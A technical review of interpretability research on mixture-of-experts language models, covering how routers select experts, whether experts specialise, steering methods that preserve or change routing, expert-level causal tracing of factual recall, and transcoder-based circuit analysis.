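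The first step of RouterInterp is to select the latents that matter to each expert. Let $h_i(x)$ be the router's score for expert $i$, and let $\tau_i(x)$ be the $k$-th highest score among the other experts. The router selects expert $i$ when the margin

$$m_i(x) = h_i(x) - \tau_i(x)$$

is positive. If latent $f$ has activation $z_f$ and direction $d_f$, removing it lowers the margin by approximately

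$$c_{if}(x) = z_f\, d_f^{\top} \nabla_x m_i(x).$$

In the earlier toy layer, the input was (1.00, 0.50). Expert 2 scored 1.0 and expert 3 just missed selection at 0.9, so expert 2's margin was 0.1. Suppose one latent has direction (0, 1) and activation 0.5. The gradient of the margin is expert 2's router row minus expert 3's, (0, 2) − (1.4, −1) = (−1.4, 3), so the latent contributes 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 to the margin. Without the latent, the margin would be −1.4 and expert 3 would run instead.

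A latent that supports an expert equally on all tokens doesn't explain why the router picks it for some of them. RouterInterp therefore ranks latents by the difference

$$S_{if} = \mathbb{E}[c_{if}^{+} \mid i \text{ selected}] - \mathbb{E}[c_{if}^{+} \mid i \text{ not selected}],$$

where $c_{if}^{+}$ is the contribution with negative values set to zero. It assigns each latent to at most one expert and keeps the top 45 for each.

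For each of these latents, the second step collects passages where the latent is active. The router selects the expert in only some of these passages, and the others help to narrow down the context that matters. A language model, Claude Sonnet 5, then reads all the passages and writes one description of when the expert runs.

In the last step, GPT-5.6 Luna uses the description to judge whether the router selected the expert in each of 100 passages. The router selected it in 15 of these passages and never in the other 85. The table gives the F1 scores, averaged over experts and layers.

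| Basis for the prediction | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE-1B-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering "selected" | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Token statistics | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Labels from strongest outputs | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| RouterInterp | 0.49 | 0.60 |

RouterInterp is clearly the best of these, but its score of 0.49 is still modest. On gpt-oss-20b, its precision is about 0.47, so the scorer is wrong about more than half of the passages it marks as "selected". A simpler method that shows the language model whole passages, without any SAE, reached 0.42. Some of RouterInterp's advantage over this method may come from longer descriptions, since its score kept rising as the researchers added latents and the descriptions grew.

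The negative passages may also be unusual. The average expert in these models receives one token in eight. If the router chose experts independently for each token, only about 1.4% of 32-token passages would never use a given expert. A score based on such passages may not hold for ordinary text, where most passages use the expert at least once.

### One topic or many

The descriptions often list things with no obvious connection. One expert in gpt-oss-20b responds to words for bruises and other injuries, to electronic components such as diodes, and to the last syllables of brand names. Lasy and colleagues hypothesise that an expert specialises in a collection of narrow, unrelated features. They call this superposed specialisation, by analogy with superposition in neurons. The alternative, which they call domain specialisation, is that an expert's features all belong to one subject.

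To compare the two, they took the 20 most predictive latents for each expert and had a language model describe each one. They then grouped the descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters and counted how many clusters each expert's latents fell into. One coherent subject should give 1. Random assignment to 50 equal clusters would give

$$50\left(1 - \left(\tfrac{49}{50}\right)^{20}\right) \approx 16.6.$$

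The averages were 11.3 for gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 for OLMoE, so the latents are more alike than a random set but far from forming a single cluster.

This is evidence against each expert covering a single cluster, but that is a very strict standard for domain specialisation. With 50 clusters for everything in the text, an expert for Java could easily have latents in separate clusters for punctuation, variable names and error messages. The count also doesn't reflect how the latents are distributed. An expert with 10 latents in one cluster and one in each of 10 others scores 11, although most people would say it has a main topic. It would be useful to compare these counts with the count for 20 latents that people agree belong to one subject.

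RouterInterp's selection rule could also raise the count. If two experts share a topic, the rule divides that topic's latents between them and may have to fill both experts' lists with less related latents. The count expected by chance is uncertain too. If the clusters differ in size, it would be below 16.6 and closer to the observed values.

A second test used 10 million tokens from 16 sources, such as scientific papers, legal texts and code. For most experts in gpt-oss-20b, most sources made up no larger a share of the expert's tokens than of all tokens, and strong preferences were rare. This makes it unlikely that experts specialize in whole subjects, at least if the subjects match the sources. Experts could still specialize in narrow tasks, which can come up in every source.

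### Why would an expert collect unrelated features?

Lasy and colleagues give two reasons to expect superposed specialisation. One is that features from unrelated subjects are seldom active together, so they can share neurons with little interference. Routing unlike tokens to the same expert would therefore help, and that expert could apply a different transformation to each kind.

Their own result fits this argument poorly, because if avoiding interference were the main influence, an expert's latents should be more varied than a random set, and they are less varied. Routers also tend to send similar vectors to similar experts, as Wang and colleagues described, which would make an expert's latents less varied. The argument also depends on which features are active on the same token, but the clusters measure similarity of meaning. Latents for triangles and circles are close in meaning but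 would seldom fire on the same token, so they could share an expert with little interference. Comparing how often latents fire together within an expert and across experts would test the argument directly.

The other reason is load balancing. Developers usually add a training penalty that pushes the router to spread tokens evenly over the experts. A small training batch contains only a few subjects, so the router has to spread each subject's tokens over many experts to keep the load even. Each expert then receives tokens from many subjects.

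The batches seem too large for this argument. OLMoE trained on batches of 4 million tokens, or about a thousand passages of 4,000 tokens each, which should cover many subjects. OpenAI has not reported the batch size for gpt-oss. The argument would be stronger if a developer computed the penalty separately on each processor's small share of the batch. Even then, it would only explain why a subject is spread over several experts. The router could satisfy the penalty equally well by dividing tokens by function, with one expert for closing brackets and another for verbs.

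Some of the mixture may instead be the result of poor routing. Lasy and colleagues set this explanation aside because MoE models perform well. But Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, found that good overall performance can hide bad choices on difficult tokens. For each token in correct solutions to mathematics problems, they compared the router's choice of experts with 32 alternative sets of the same size, measuring how much probability the model gave to the next token of the solution.

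The router's choice hardly mattered on easy tokens. On the hardest 13% of tokens in gpt-oss-20b, its choice was the best of the 33 options tested only 1.8% of the time, less than the 3% expected from a random pick. The best alternative raised the probability of the correct token from 26% to 38%. Picking the best of 33 options exaggerates that gain, so the router's low rank is the more convincing result. OLMoE's router did better, ranking first on 6.4% of its hardest tokens. Yoon and colleagues attribute the problem to training, which never tests the experts that the router leaves out. An odd combination of features could therefore persist from early in training without serving any purpose. It is not known how many of the unrelated latents arose this way.

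### Routing decisions and strong outputs

This appears to contradict Herbst and colleagues, who found that most experts have a single task that a short label can describe. Much of the disagreement arises because the two groups measured different things. The labels describe only an expert's strongest outputs, whereas Lasy and colleagues looked at every token the router sends to the expert, including those for which the expert adds almost nothing. Both descriptions would be correct if an expert received many kinds of tokens but produced large outputs for only one kind.

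The scores are also on different scales. Always answering "yes" scores 0.67 in the test by Herbst and colleagues and 0.26 in the RouterInterp test. The scorer used by Herbst and colleagues also accepted a rough match, while the RouterInterp scorer required the context to fit.

Lasy and colleagues removed some of these differences by generating labels with the other group's method and scoring them on their own test. The labels did worse than RouterInterp's descriptions on both models, and 19% of the OLMoE labels were so narrow that they scored zero. A label for an expert's strongest outputs is therefore a poor guide to when the router will select that expert, though it may still describe those outputs accurately.

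*SAE Interprets MoE* comes closer to settling that point, because it measures contributions to the layer's output and covers more than the strongest cases. For each expert in layer 30 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, GPT-5.5 described up to 2,000 of the latents it dominates. Many experts were coherent. For one, 87% of the descriptions concerned Java, compared with 2% in a random sample from the other experts. The shares for three other example experts ranged from 59% to 79%.

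But more than a dozen of the 128 expert labels join themes with no obvious connection, such as "coding algorithms and musculoskeletal fitness" or "Christian theology and role-playing game mechanics". This is probably an undercount, because GPT-5.5 wrote each label from a list of common words, with a nine-word limit and an instruction to drop the lighter themes if they did not all fit. So some experts do contribute to unrelated concepts, and weak outputs on stray tokens do not fully explain the mixture.

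The results conflict on how common such experts are. The Qwen3 results suggest that most experts have one or two main themes, while the cluster counts for gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE suggest many more. Differences in either the models or the methods could explain this. A direct test would measure the size of the output from gpt-oss-20b's injury-and-diode expert on each kind of token. If the outputs are large for both, the expert has at least two tasks. If they are large for only one, a single label would describe most of what the expert adds to the model, although it would still miss many of the tokens that the router sends to it.

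## Steering vectors that change the routing

In an MoE model, the router chooses experts based on the residual stream, which is also where researchers usually add steering vectors. The added vector can therefore change which experts run as well as the input they receive.

### How a vector changes the expert

Suppose a layer has two experts and runs only the one with the higher score. The activation has three entries. Expert 1's score is the first entry and expert 2's score is the second, so the third doesn't affect the routing.

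| Vector added | Resulting activation | Score of expert 1 | Score of expert 2 | Expert that runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1.0, 0.9, 0) | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| (−0.2, 0, 1) | (0.8, 0.9, 1) | 0.8 | 0.9 | 2 |
| (0, 0, 1) | (1.0, 0.9, 1) | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1 |

In this example, the third entry represents the behaviour the researcher wants. The steering vector in the second row raises it by 1 but also lowers the first entry by 0.2, perhaps because the two sets of example prompts differed slightly in subject. The change to the first entry puts expert 2 ahead. If expert 2 responds differently to the third entry, the steering may do little or have some unintended effect. The last row removes the part of the vector that affects the router's scores, which leaves (0, 0, 1), so expert 1 still runs.

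More generally, let $r_i$ and $r_j$ be the router's rows for two experts, and let expert $i$ lead by a margin $m$. Adding $\alpha v$ puts expert $j$ ahead when

$$\alpha\,(r_j - r_i)\cdot v > m.$$

In the example, the condition is $0.2\alpha > 0.1$, so the routing switches once $\alpha$ exceeds 0.5. Margins vary from token to token, so one vector can reroute some tokens in a sentence and not others. In a layer that runs several experts, the vector can also change how their outputs are weighted without changing which experts are selected.

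### Keeping the original experts

Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *RARE*, apply the same correction to real models. If $R$ is the router's matrix, any vector $\delta$ with $R\delta = 0$ leaves every expert's score unchanged. These vectors form the null space of $R$. Let the columns of $Q$ be perpendicular unit vectors that span the rows of $R$. RARE then replaces the steering vector $u$ with its projection onto the null space:

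$$h' = h + (I - QQ^{\top})\,u.$$

Removing the part of a steering vector that changes the router's scores usually leaves most of the vector intact. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts per layer and a residual stream of 2,048 entries, so a random vector would lose about 6% of its squared length. A real steering vector may lose more, since routers rely mainly on the dimensions where activations are large.

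The projection protects only the router in the layer where the researcher adds the vector. The experts and the next attention layer then transform the edited activation and can move the change into directions that the next router uses. Results from Ye and colleagues suggest this will happen often. They trained probes to predict a token's top expert in the next layer. The probes were right about 65% to 75% of the time when they used the part of the activation that the current router ignores, compared with about 35% when they used the part it reads.

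RARE therefore adds a correction at later layers. It first runs the model without steering and stores each router's input, $h^0$. In the steered run, it replaces the input $h'$ at each protected layer with

$$\tilde{h} = h^0 + (I - QQ^{\top})(h' - h^0).$$

The router's scores then match those of the unsteered run, while the experts still receive the rest of the change. The extra run roughly doubles the computation. The correction also prevents any rerouting that the new behaviour might have needed.

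### What RARE achieved

Zhang and colleagues tested RARE on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Mixtral-8x7B, Phi-3.5-MoE, Phi-mini-MoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and gpt-oss-20b. They added vectors at 16 to 30 layers, which was more than half of the layers in every model. They also compared five ways of computing the vector. The most effective on average, AffineGaussian, starts from the usual difference in means $\Delta\mu$ and adjusts its direction:

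$$u = \alpha\,\lVert \Delta\mu \rVert\,\frac{G\,\Delta\mu}{\lVert G\,\Delta\mu \rVert}, \qquad G = (\Sigma_{+} + \rho I)^{1/2}(\Sigma_{-} + \rho I)^{-1/2}.$$

$\Sigma_{+}$ and $\Sigma_{-}$ are the covariances of the activations for wanted and unwanted examples, and $\rho$ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. Roughly, $G$ enlarges directions in which the wanted examples vary more and shrinks those in which the unwanted examples vary more.

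One test used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with a misconception. The researchers computed vectors from 200 questions and tested them on 200 others. A model got a question right if it gave the true answer a higher probability than any of the listed false ones. In a second test, on factual editing, they computed a separate vector for each of 200 facts and counted an edit as successful if a chosen false answer became more likely than the true one. The table gives averages over the six models, in per cent.

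| Method | TruthfulQA accuracy | Successful edits | Neighbouring facts unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 41.0 | 16.8 | 85.0 |
| RepE, an earlier method, without projection | 42.2 | 28.8 | 68.8 |
| Difference in means, with RARE | 46.5 | 80.4 | 13.8 |
| Linear discriminant analysis, with RARE | 55.8 | 94.8 | 39.5 |
| AffineGaussian, with RARE | 58.6 | 96.3 | 22.9 |

AffineGaussian raised TruthfulQA scores by 12.5 to 23.5 points on every model, which is too much to be noise. The editing result is less impressive than it looks, because in most cases the edited models also preferred the false answer for neighbouring facts. If an edit moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, for example, the model would usually prefer "Rome" as the location of another Paris landmark too. So the vectors seem to have made "Rome" a more likely answer in general. This is unsurprising, because the researchers built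 them from five phrasings of the same question, each paired once with the true answer and once with the false one.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from preserving the routing. With RARE, steering by the difference in means gained 5.5 points on TruthfulQA over no steering, and switching to AffineGaussian while keeping RARE added another 12.1. Zhang and colleagues did not run either test with the same vectors and the projection turned off. Comparing against RepE does not isolate the projection's effect because RepE computes its vectors differently.

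### Subject and manner

The case for preserving the routing rests partly on a claim by Zhang and colleagues that the choice of experts depends mainly on the subject of a request and much less on the manner of the answer. If so, a model can change how it answers without changing experts, and any rerouting that steering causes is likely to be an unwanted side effect.

They tested this with coding tasks and with translation tasks between Cherokee and English. For each request they made a second version, which began with a fixed prefix meant to make the model decline. They then compared the router's probabilities $p$ and $q$ for two requests using the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

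$$\mathrm{JS}(p, q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log\frac{q_i}{m_i}, \qquad m_i = \frac{p_i + q_i}{2},$$

averaged over tokens and layers. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

Adding the prefix changed the routing by only 0.0098 for coding and 0.0346 for translation. The divergence between coding and translation was 0.4149, or 0.3379 when both had the prefix.

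The comparison is uneven, however, because the researchers left out the prefix's own tokens. The two versions of a request therefore had exactly the same words, while the coding and translation requests had different words and sometimes probably different languages. The researchers also measured routing on the tokens of the request, before the model had written any of its answer. The results are good evidence that an instruction at the start of a prompt has little effect on the routing of the words after it, but much weaker evidence about whether two ways of answering use the same experts.

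### Switching experts on or off

Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation*, take the opposite approach. Their method, SteerMoE, adds no vector and steers by changing which experts run. It starts with pairs of prompts that differ in some behaviour and counts how often the router selects each expert. For expert $e$,

$$\Delta_e = \frac{A_e^{(1)}}{N^{(1)}} - \frac{A_e^{(2)}}{N^{(2)}},$$

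where $A_e$ is the number of tokens sent to the expert and $N$ is the total number of tokens in that set of prompts. To encourage the first behaviour, SteerMoE switches on experts with the most positive $\Delta_e$ and switches off those with the most negative.

It does this by editing the router's scores, after converting them to log-probabilities $s$:

$$s_e \leftarrow \max_j s_j + \varepsilon \ \text{ (on)}, \qquad s_e \leftarrow \min_j s_j - \varepsilon \ \text{ (off)},$$

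with $\varepsilon$ around 0.01. Switching an expert on is the more drastic of the two. In the four-expert toy layer from the start of the report, expert 4 had the lowest score and a weight of only 0.046. Switching it on would make it run alongside expert 1 with about half the total weight. Switching an expert off just lets the next one in line take its place.

One behaviour Fayyaz and colleagues studied was faithfulness to documents, meaning whether a model answers from a supplied text or from memory. Each pair was a question with and without the Wikipedia passage that answers it, and they counted only the question's tokens. In gpt-oss-120b, they switched on 5 of the model's 4,608 experts and switched off 100.

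Qwen3-30B-A3B's share of correct responses rose from 28% to 45% when the documents contradicted each other, and from 47% to 59% when the answer was missing and the model was supposed to say so. On MQuAKE, where the text states something false and the faithful answer repeats it, its score rose from 81% to 97%. gpt-oss-120b improved on all five faithfulness tests, but OLMoE's score on MQuAKE fell from 97% to 94%.

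Qwen3's MQuAKE score was 86% with 100 experts switched off and reached 97% only with 500 off, about 8% of the model's experts. When experts were ranked by log-odds ratio, which favors rarely used ones, the score never rose above 84%. The effect therefore seems to depend on many frequently used experts rather than on a few that specialize in reading documents.

Scores on a control test, MCTest, hardly changed. But MCTest also gives the model a text to read, so it doesn't test for an obvious possible side effect, that switching off the "memory" experts makes the model worse at recalling facts without a text.

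### Forcing a route through several layers

Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, tested more directly how much the choice of experts matters. They picked example tokens for a format or a topic and found the expert in each layer that most often ranked first for those tokens. They added 8 to these experts' scores across a range of layers in Qwen3-30B-A3B. As a control, they did the same with randomly chosen experts.

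The format test used the colon in a Python type annotation, after which the model normally writes the name of a type. When the researchers forced that colon onto the experts used for colons in clock times, 79% of the characters that followed were digits, compared with 9% without steering and 2% with random experts.

Topics were much harder to change. Experts chosen using Chinese words about religion made English religious words seven times as likely as random experts did, but their total probability was still below 1%. For money, related words also became more likely, but the model wrote no more of them than it did with random experts. Athmaram and colleagues suggest that a format sustains itself once started, because each digit makes another digit more likely. Forcing the route for only the first four tokens raised the share of digits to 60%.

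This is consistent with the coding and translation measurements, because the subject of a text can have a large effect on routing even if routing has little effect on the subject. But it is another reason to think routing may matter for the manner of an answer, since format is part of the manner.

The forced experts also had large weights, about 0.96 compared with 0.42 for an expert that ranks first naturally. With a weight of 0.42, the religion experts still made religious words 3.45 times as likely as in the unsteered model. With a weight of 0.125, an equal share among eight experts, the effect disappeared. Results for religion in other models, relative to random experts, ranged from 3.2 times in Qwen1.5-MoE to 0.2 times in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, so forcing a route may not be useful on a new model.

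### Reducing reasoning effort

Reasoning models often keep checking an answer long after finding it. Wang, Fayyaz and Peng (2026), in *Routes of Reasoning*, tried to reduce this by switching off experts. They first had GPT-5.5 label each sentence of a model's reasoning as planning, execution, restatement, recall of a fact, reflection or conclusion.

A probe predicted these labels from only the 128 router scores of one layer in Qwen3-30B-A3B with a macro-F1 of 0.608, compared with 0.658 for a probe on the full residual stream and 0.096 for always guessing the most common label. Combining router scores from nine layers raised this to 0.659. So routing varies with what the model is doing, even within a single problem, which limits the claim about subject and manner.

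Wang, Fayyaz and Peng then applied SteerMoE's rule to four models and four benchmarks, using separate development problems to choose the experts. In all 16 combinations, the best choice included switching off experts that run more often during planning. This reduced generated tokens by a median of 30.4%, and accuracy never fell by more than 0.5 percentage points. Switching the same number of random experts made the output longer in 14 of the 16 combinations, and an instruction to be brief shortened the output less than the chosen experts did in all 16.

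On 100 mathematics problems, switching off 200 planning experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B shortened its output by 22%, while switching off reflection experts lengthened it by 5%. The proposed explanation for this difference is that each new round of checking begins with a plan to check.

A further experiment with Qwen3.6 supports this. Switching off the planning experts only until the model's first answer made little difference, reducing the tokens needed to reach that answer from 441 to 422. Switching them off only after the first answer produced the full saving. The researchers also had the model continue from 314 points after the first answer. With normal routing, the next plan started a new approach in 23 cases and wrapped up in 23. With the planning experts off, it started a new approach in 11 cases and wrapped up in 68.

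The model still plans without its "planning experts", so the name better describes when those experts run than what they do. A single language model also assigned the labels, and the paper reports no human check of them. Neither problem affects the measured savings, but both make it harder to explain why the method works or to predict whether it will work on models larger than the largest one tested, which has 120 billion parameters.

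### Does rerouting impair ordinary steering?

Ordinary steering can work on MoE models. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) steered the dense Qwen3-8B and the MoE model gpt-oss-20b with difference-in-means vectors for personality and behaviour. For general traits such as sarcasm, full-strength steering raised the average score by 21.4 points out of 100 in the dense model and 11.3 in the MoE model. The gain was smaller in the MoE model for all four groups of traits. Rerouting could be part of the reason, but Zeng and colleagues point to differences in post-training, and gpt-oss-20b already expressed more of the general traits strongly before steering.

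The more direct evidence conflicts. Zhang and colleagues found that preserving the routing helped steering a great deal for one other behaviour. Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) added a vector at one layer chosen by search and found that routing did not impair ordinary steering in gpt-oss-20b, Mixtral or OLMoE (*Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*).

The number of layers is a more likely explanation for this difference than the choice of model, which can't fully explain it because both studies include gpt-oss-20b and Mixtral. A vector added at 20 layers can shift the router's scores 20 times, and each shift can affect the layers after it. Searching for the best single layer also tends to avoid layers where rerouting would spoil the result.

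Strength could matter too, because a longer vector makes more tokens change experts. The RARE comparison used AffineGaussian vectors, which before any projection were 1.75 times as long as the difference in means. It used the same strength with and without preserved routing, although the best strength for one may be too high for the other. Holding the routing fixed at several strengths and numbers of layers would separate these effects, and the same control is useful in activation patching.

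The harm from rerouting may also depend on the task, since sending a token to a new expert matters only if that expert processes it differently. Yoon and colleagues found that the choice of experts hardly mattered for easy tokens, and that forcing the route changed a text's format much more than its topic. Rerouting might therefore interfere more with steering format than with steering topic, but none of these studies tested that.

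## Tracing a recalled fact to individual experts

Activation patching can show that a particular layer helps a model recall a fact. In an MoE model, the layer's output is a sum over several experts, so the information could have come from any one of them or from all of them together. In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these cases in Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral-8x7B.

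### Clean and corrupted runs

The facts come from CounterFact, a dataset that pairs each true answer with a false one. For the prompt "Virginia State Route 33 is located in", the true answer is "Virginia" and the false one is "Milan". The researchers measured the model's preference as a difference in logits,

$$\Delta = \ell(\text{true}) - \ell(\text{false}).$$

Each increase of 1 in $\Delta$ multiplies the odds of the true answer over the false one by about 2.7.

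In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally. In the corrupted run, it processes the same prompt with strong random noise added to the embeddings of the subject, here "Virginia State Route 33". The noise leaves enough information for the model to predict that the answer is a place, but removes most of the information about which road the prompt concerns. In Qwen3, the noise lowered $\Delta$ by 5.7 on average.

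Lu and colleagues kept only facts with single-token answers, where the model clearly favored the correct answer without noise and did clearly worse with it. They collected 256 facts for each model, used half to choose a layer and an expert, and tested those choices on the other half.

### Patching the block, then one expert

The researchers first treated each MoE layer as a single block. They recorded its output at the last token of the prompt in the clean run, copied it into the corrupted run and measured how far $\Delta$ recovered, which they call the rescue. Rescue was highest at layer 44 of 48 in Qwen3 and layer 19 of 32 in Mixtral.

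The second step splits the block's output into contributions from experts. An expert's contribution is its routing weight times its output, or zero if the router did not select it:

$$c_e(x) = g_e(x)\,E_e(x), \qquad \delta_e = c_e(x_{\text{clean}}) - c_e(x_{\text{corrupted}}).$$

Adding $\delta_e$ to the block's output in the corrupted run restores one expert's contribution and leaves the others unchanged. In the following made-up example, two experts are active in each run.

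| Expert | Clean contribution | Corrupted contribution | Patch $\delta_e$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0) | (0.5, 0) | (0.1, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 0.4) | Not selected | (0, 0.4) |
| 3 | Not selected | (0, −0.3) | (0, 0.3) |

The corrupted output is (0.5, −0.3). Patching only expert 2 changes it to (0.5, 0.1), and applying all three patches gives the clean output, (0.6, 0.4). Because the routing is held fixed, the output with only expert 2 patched contains contributions from three experts, a combination this router would never produce by itself.

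Lu and colleagues considered only experts that were active in the clean run for at least half of the first set of facts, to avoid picking one that did well on only one or two facts. From these, they chose the expert with the highest average rescue. On the second set, they measured its specificity, which is its rescue minus that of other experts active in the same layer on the same prompt.

| | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Mixtral-8x7B |
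|---|---|---|
| Rescue from the whole block | +0.901 (layer 44) | +0.457 (layer 19) |
| Rescue from the selected expert | +0.463 (expert 69) | +0.099 (expert 6) |
| Specificity of that expert | +0.400 | −0.175 |

### Expert 69 in Qwen3

Layer 44 recovers only about 16% of what the noise destroyed. Expert 69 accounts for 51% of that recovery, which is a lot for one of eight active experts but only about 8% of the total loss. The true answer never became the model's top prediction. Lu and colleagues also patched only the last token, so the experiment can't detect experts that affect the answer earlier in the prompt, for example at the subject tokens.

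Within those limits, the result is solid. The same expert ranked first in all 25 tested combinations of data split and selection threshold. A patch from a different fact had almost no effect (−0.032), so the expert's output carries information specific to the fact. Most of the rescue came from raising the true answer's score rather than lowering the false one's.

Expert 69's advantage comes partly from its larger patches. It led the active expert with the most similar routing weight by 0.459, but scaling both patches to the same length reduced the lead to 0.188. Expert 69 also ranked first among the active experts in only 53 of the 115 cases where the researchers could rank it.

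The results by type of fact suggest that expert 69 has a narrower role than general factual recall. Its average rescue was +1.39 for the place where someone worked, +1.24 for the region that contains a place and +1.07 for a country, but only +0.02 for genres and +0.04 for the position an athlete plays. Each average covers just five to seven facts, but the pattern fits an expert that helps to produce place names. Yet the router selected it on 116 of the 128 test prompts, when an average expert would be selected on eight. As with the expert labels, selection does not show that an expert contributed much.

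### The pair in Mixtral

The specificity of −0.175 makes expert 6 in Mixtral look worse than it is compared with its peers. The router selected expert 6 in the clean run on only 83 of the 128 test prompts. On those 83, expert 6 trailed the other active expert by 0.081, or by 0.062 with patches of equal length. Most of the negative score therefore comes from the other 45 prompts, where expert 6 had no clean contribution to restore. The experiment failed to find one expert that matters across many facts, but this does not establish that expert 6 is worse than its partner.

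Restoring both experts from the clean run gave a rescue of +0.461, about the same as restoring the whole block. This match is close to guaranteed, since the block's clean output is the sum of the two experts' contributions. Lu and colleagues therefore compared the pair with a random sample of other pairs from the same layer, and its rescue was higher by 0.303 on average.

Much of this advantage also follows from the design, because patching an expert that ran in neither the clean nor the corrupted run has no effect. On 58 of the 128 prompts, both runs used the same two experts, so 15 of the 27 alternative pairs do nothing. A better comparison uses only experts that ran in at least one of the two runs. This was possible on the other 70 prompts, where the clean pair led by 0.176. That result is decent evidence that the information in Mixtral depends on which pair the router selects, though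 the effect is smaller than the headline figure.

### Why two models cannot identify the cause

A single expert mattered more in Qwen3 than in Mixtral, even though Qwen3 uses eight experts at a time and Mixtral uses two. Lu and colleagues suggest that dividing a layer into 128 experts instead of 8 may let each one take on a narrower role. This is plausible, since a Mixtral expert has about 19 times as many neurons as a Qwen3 expert.

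But the two models also differ in their tokenizers, training data, optimisation and load balancing, and Mixtral's experts may have started as copies of one dense network. The filters also kept different facts for each model. Because all of these factors changed at once, the experiment cannot show which of them caused the difference, and adding more facts would not help. Separating them would require models trained on the same data with the same tokenizer, varying only the number of experts or only the number that run.

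Such a set should include a dense model, which this study lacked. Without one, it is unclear how much of expert 69's effect depends on its being an expert. An equally small group of neurons, chosen just as carefully from a dense layer, might recover as much.

### What fixed routing leaves out

The +0.463 measures what expert 69 added given the router's choices. It does not predict the effect of deleting the expert, say to make the model forget certain facts, because the router would then pick a replacement and later layers might reroute the token too.

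Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, measured the importance of those later changes. They replaced one active expert with an inactive one at up to three layers and recorded how the model's preference between two answers to a multiple-choice question shifted. They also predicted each shift from derivatives, using a more accurate method related to the gradient shortcut for finding circuits. The table gives averages in logits for 24 questions.

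| | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Gemma 4 26B-A4B |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error, later experts free to change | 0.0553 | 0.1215 |
| Prediction error, later experts held fixed | 0.0002 | 0.0014 |
| Average size of the effect that remains when they are fixed | 91% | 93% |

Estimates from derivatives are almost exact when the later layers keep the same experts, and nearly all of the error arises when those layers switch experts. Computing the derivatives at twenty points along the path instead of five made almost no difference, because the jump caused by a switch falls between two points and does not appear in the derivative at either one.

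The last row is fairly reassuring for studies that hold routing fixed, since the effects stay about as large on average. But some individual effects may have grown while others shrank or even changed sign, and a circuit depends on the individual effects.

Xu and colleagues also built a predictor that estimates the effect of switches from the router scores and expert outputs of the unedited run, including the outputs of experts that narrowly missed selection. It cut the error by 60% to 63% on three sets of questions for Qwen3.6 and by 22% to 47% for Gemma 4. The predictor currently takes more computation than running the edited model, so direct testing is the better choice for a researcher with a short list of experts.

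### Transcoders and attribution graphs

Patching identifies a component that matters but does not explain what it computes or what it passes on. Circuit tracing tries to do both for a single prompt. It usually relies on transcoders, which *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* (2024) applied to circuit analysis. A transcoder resembles an SAE, except that it predicts a feed-forward network's output from its input instead of reconstructing one activation. In the notation of Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*,

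$$z_\ell = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\ell} h_\ell + b_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{m}_\ell = W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell} z_\ell + b_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell},$$

where $h_\ell$ is the network's input, $\hat{m}_\ell$ is the predicted output and only a few entries of $z_\ell$ are active.

Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) used cross-layer transcoders, whose latents also write to later layers, so the same concept doesn't need a separate copy at every layer. Substituting these transcoders for the feed-forward networks gives a replacement model that is easier to analyse than the original.

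Suppose that one latent writes the direction $f$ and a later one reads the direction $g$. If a researcher freezes the attention patterns and other nonlinear steps at their values for the prompt, everything between the two latents is a linear map $J$, and the strength of the connection is

$$a = f^{\top} J\, g.$$

The nodes of an attribution graph are the active latents, the input tokens and the likely outputs, and the edges are the connections between them. Pruning removes the nodes and edges with little influence on the output.

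The graph describes the replacement model, which may not work like the original. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a toy model with a known circuit. The transcoder replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of direct connections, and its outputs still matched the toy model's.

### Replacing the block or each expert

For an MoE model, a researcher first has to decide what the transcoder replaces. If it replaces the whole layer, there is one dictionary per layer and the usual software needs little change. The documentation of *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for building these graphs, lists a cross-layer transcoder for gpt-oss-20b. However, the transcoder then also replaces the router, so the graph does not show whether a latent is active because of what an expert computed or because of which expert ran.

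A separate transcoder for each expert would preserve that distinction. But these transcoders would have the same shortage of data as SAEs trained inside experts, and they would not explain the router's choices.

Transcoder width is a further problem. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) trained transcoders on a whole MoE layer of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The layer has 131,584 neurons, and a typical transcoder for a model of this size has 262,144 latents, or about one for each sign of each neuron. Even a perfect transcoder of that width could do little more than copy the neurons. With standard training, the transcoder's latents closely matched 26% of the neurons. Initializing the latents with the neurons' own directions raised this to 44%.

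They recommend at least four latents per neuron, or over half a million for this layer, and in practice advise against using transcoders on MoE models at all. This advice is a little too strong given evidence from only one layer, since a latent that matches no single neuron could represent a useful combination of several. However, in the dense models they studied, such latents tended to differ between training runs.

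Their alternative, described in *ADAG* (2026), is to build the graph from the neurons themselves. The procedure leaves the model's forward pass unchanged, modifies the backward pass so that the model becomes locally linear, and keeps the neurons whose estimated contribution to the output exceeds a threshold. This needs no training, and each neuron already belongs to a known expert.

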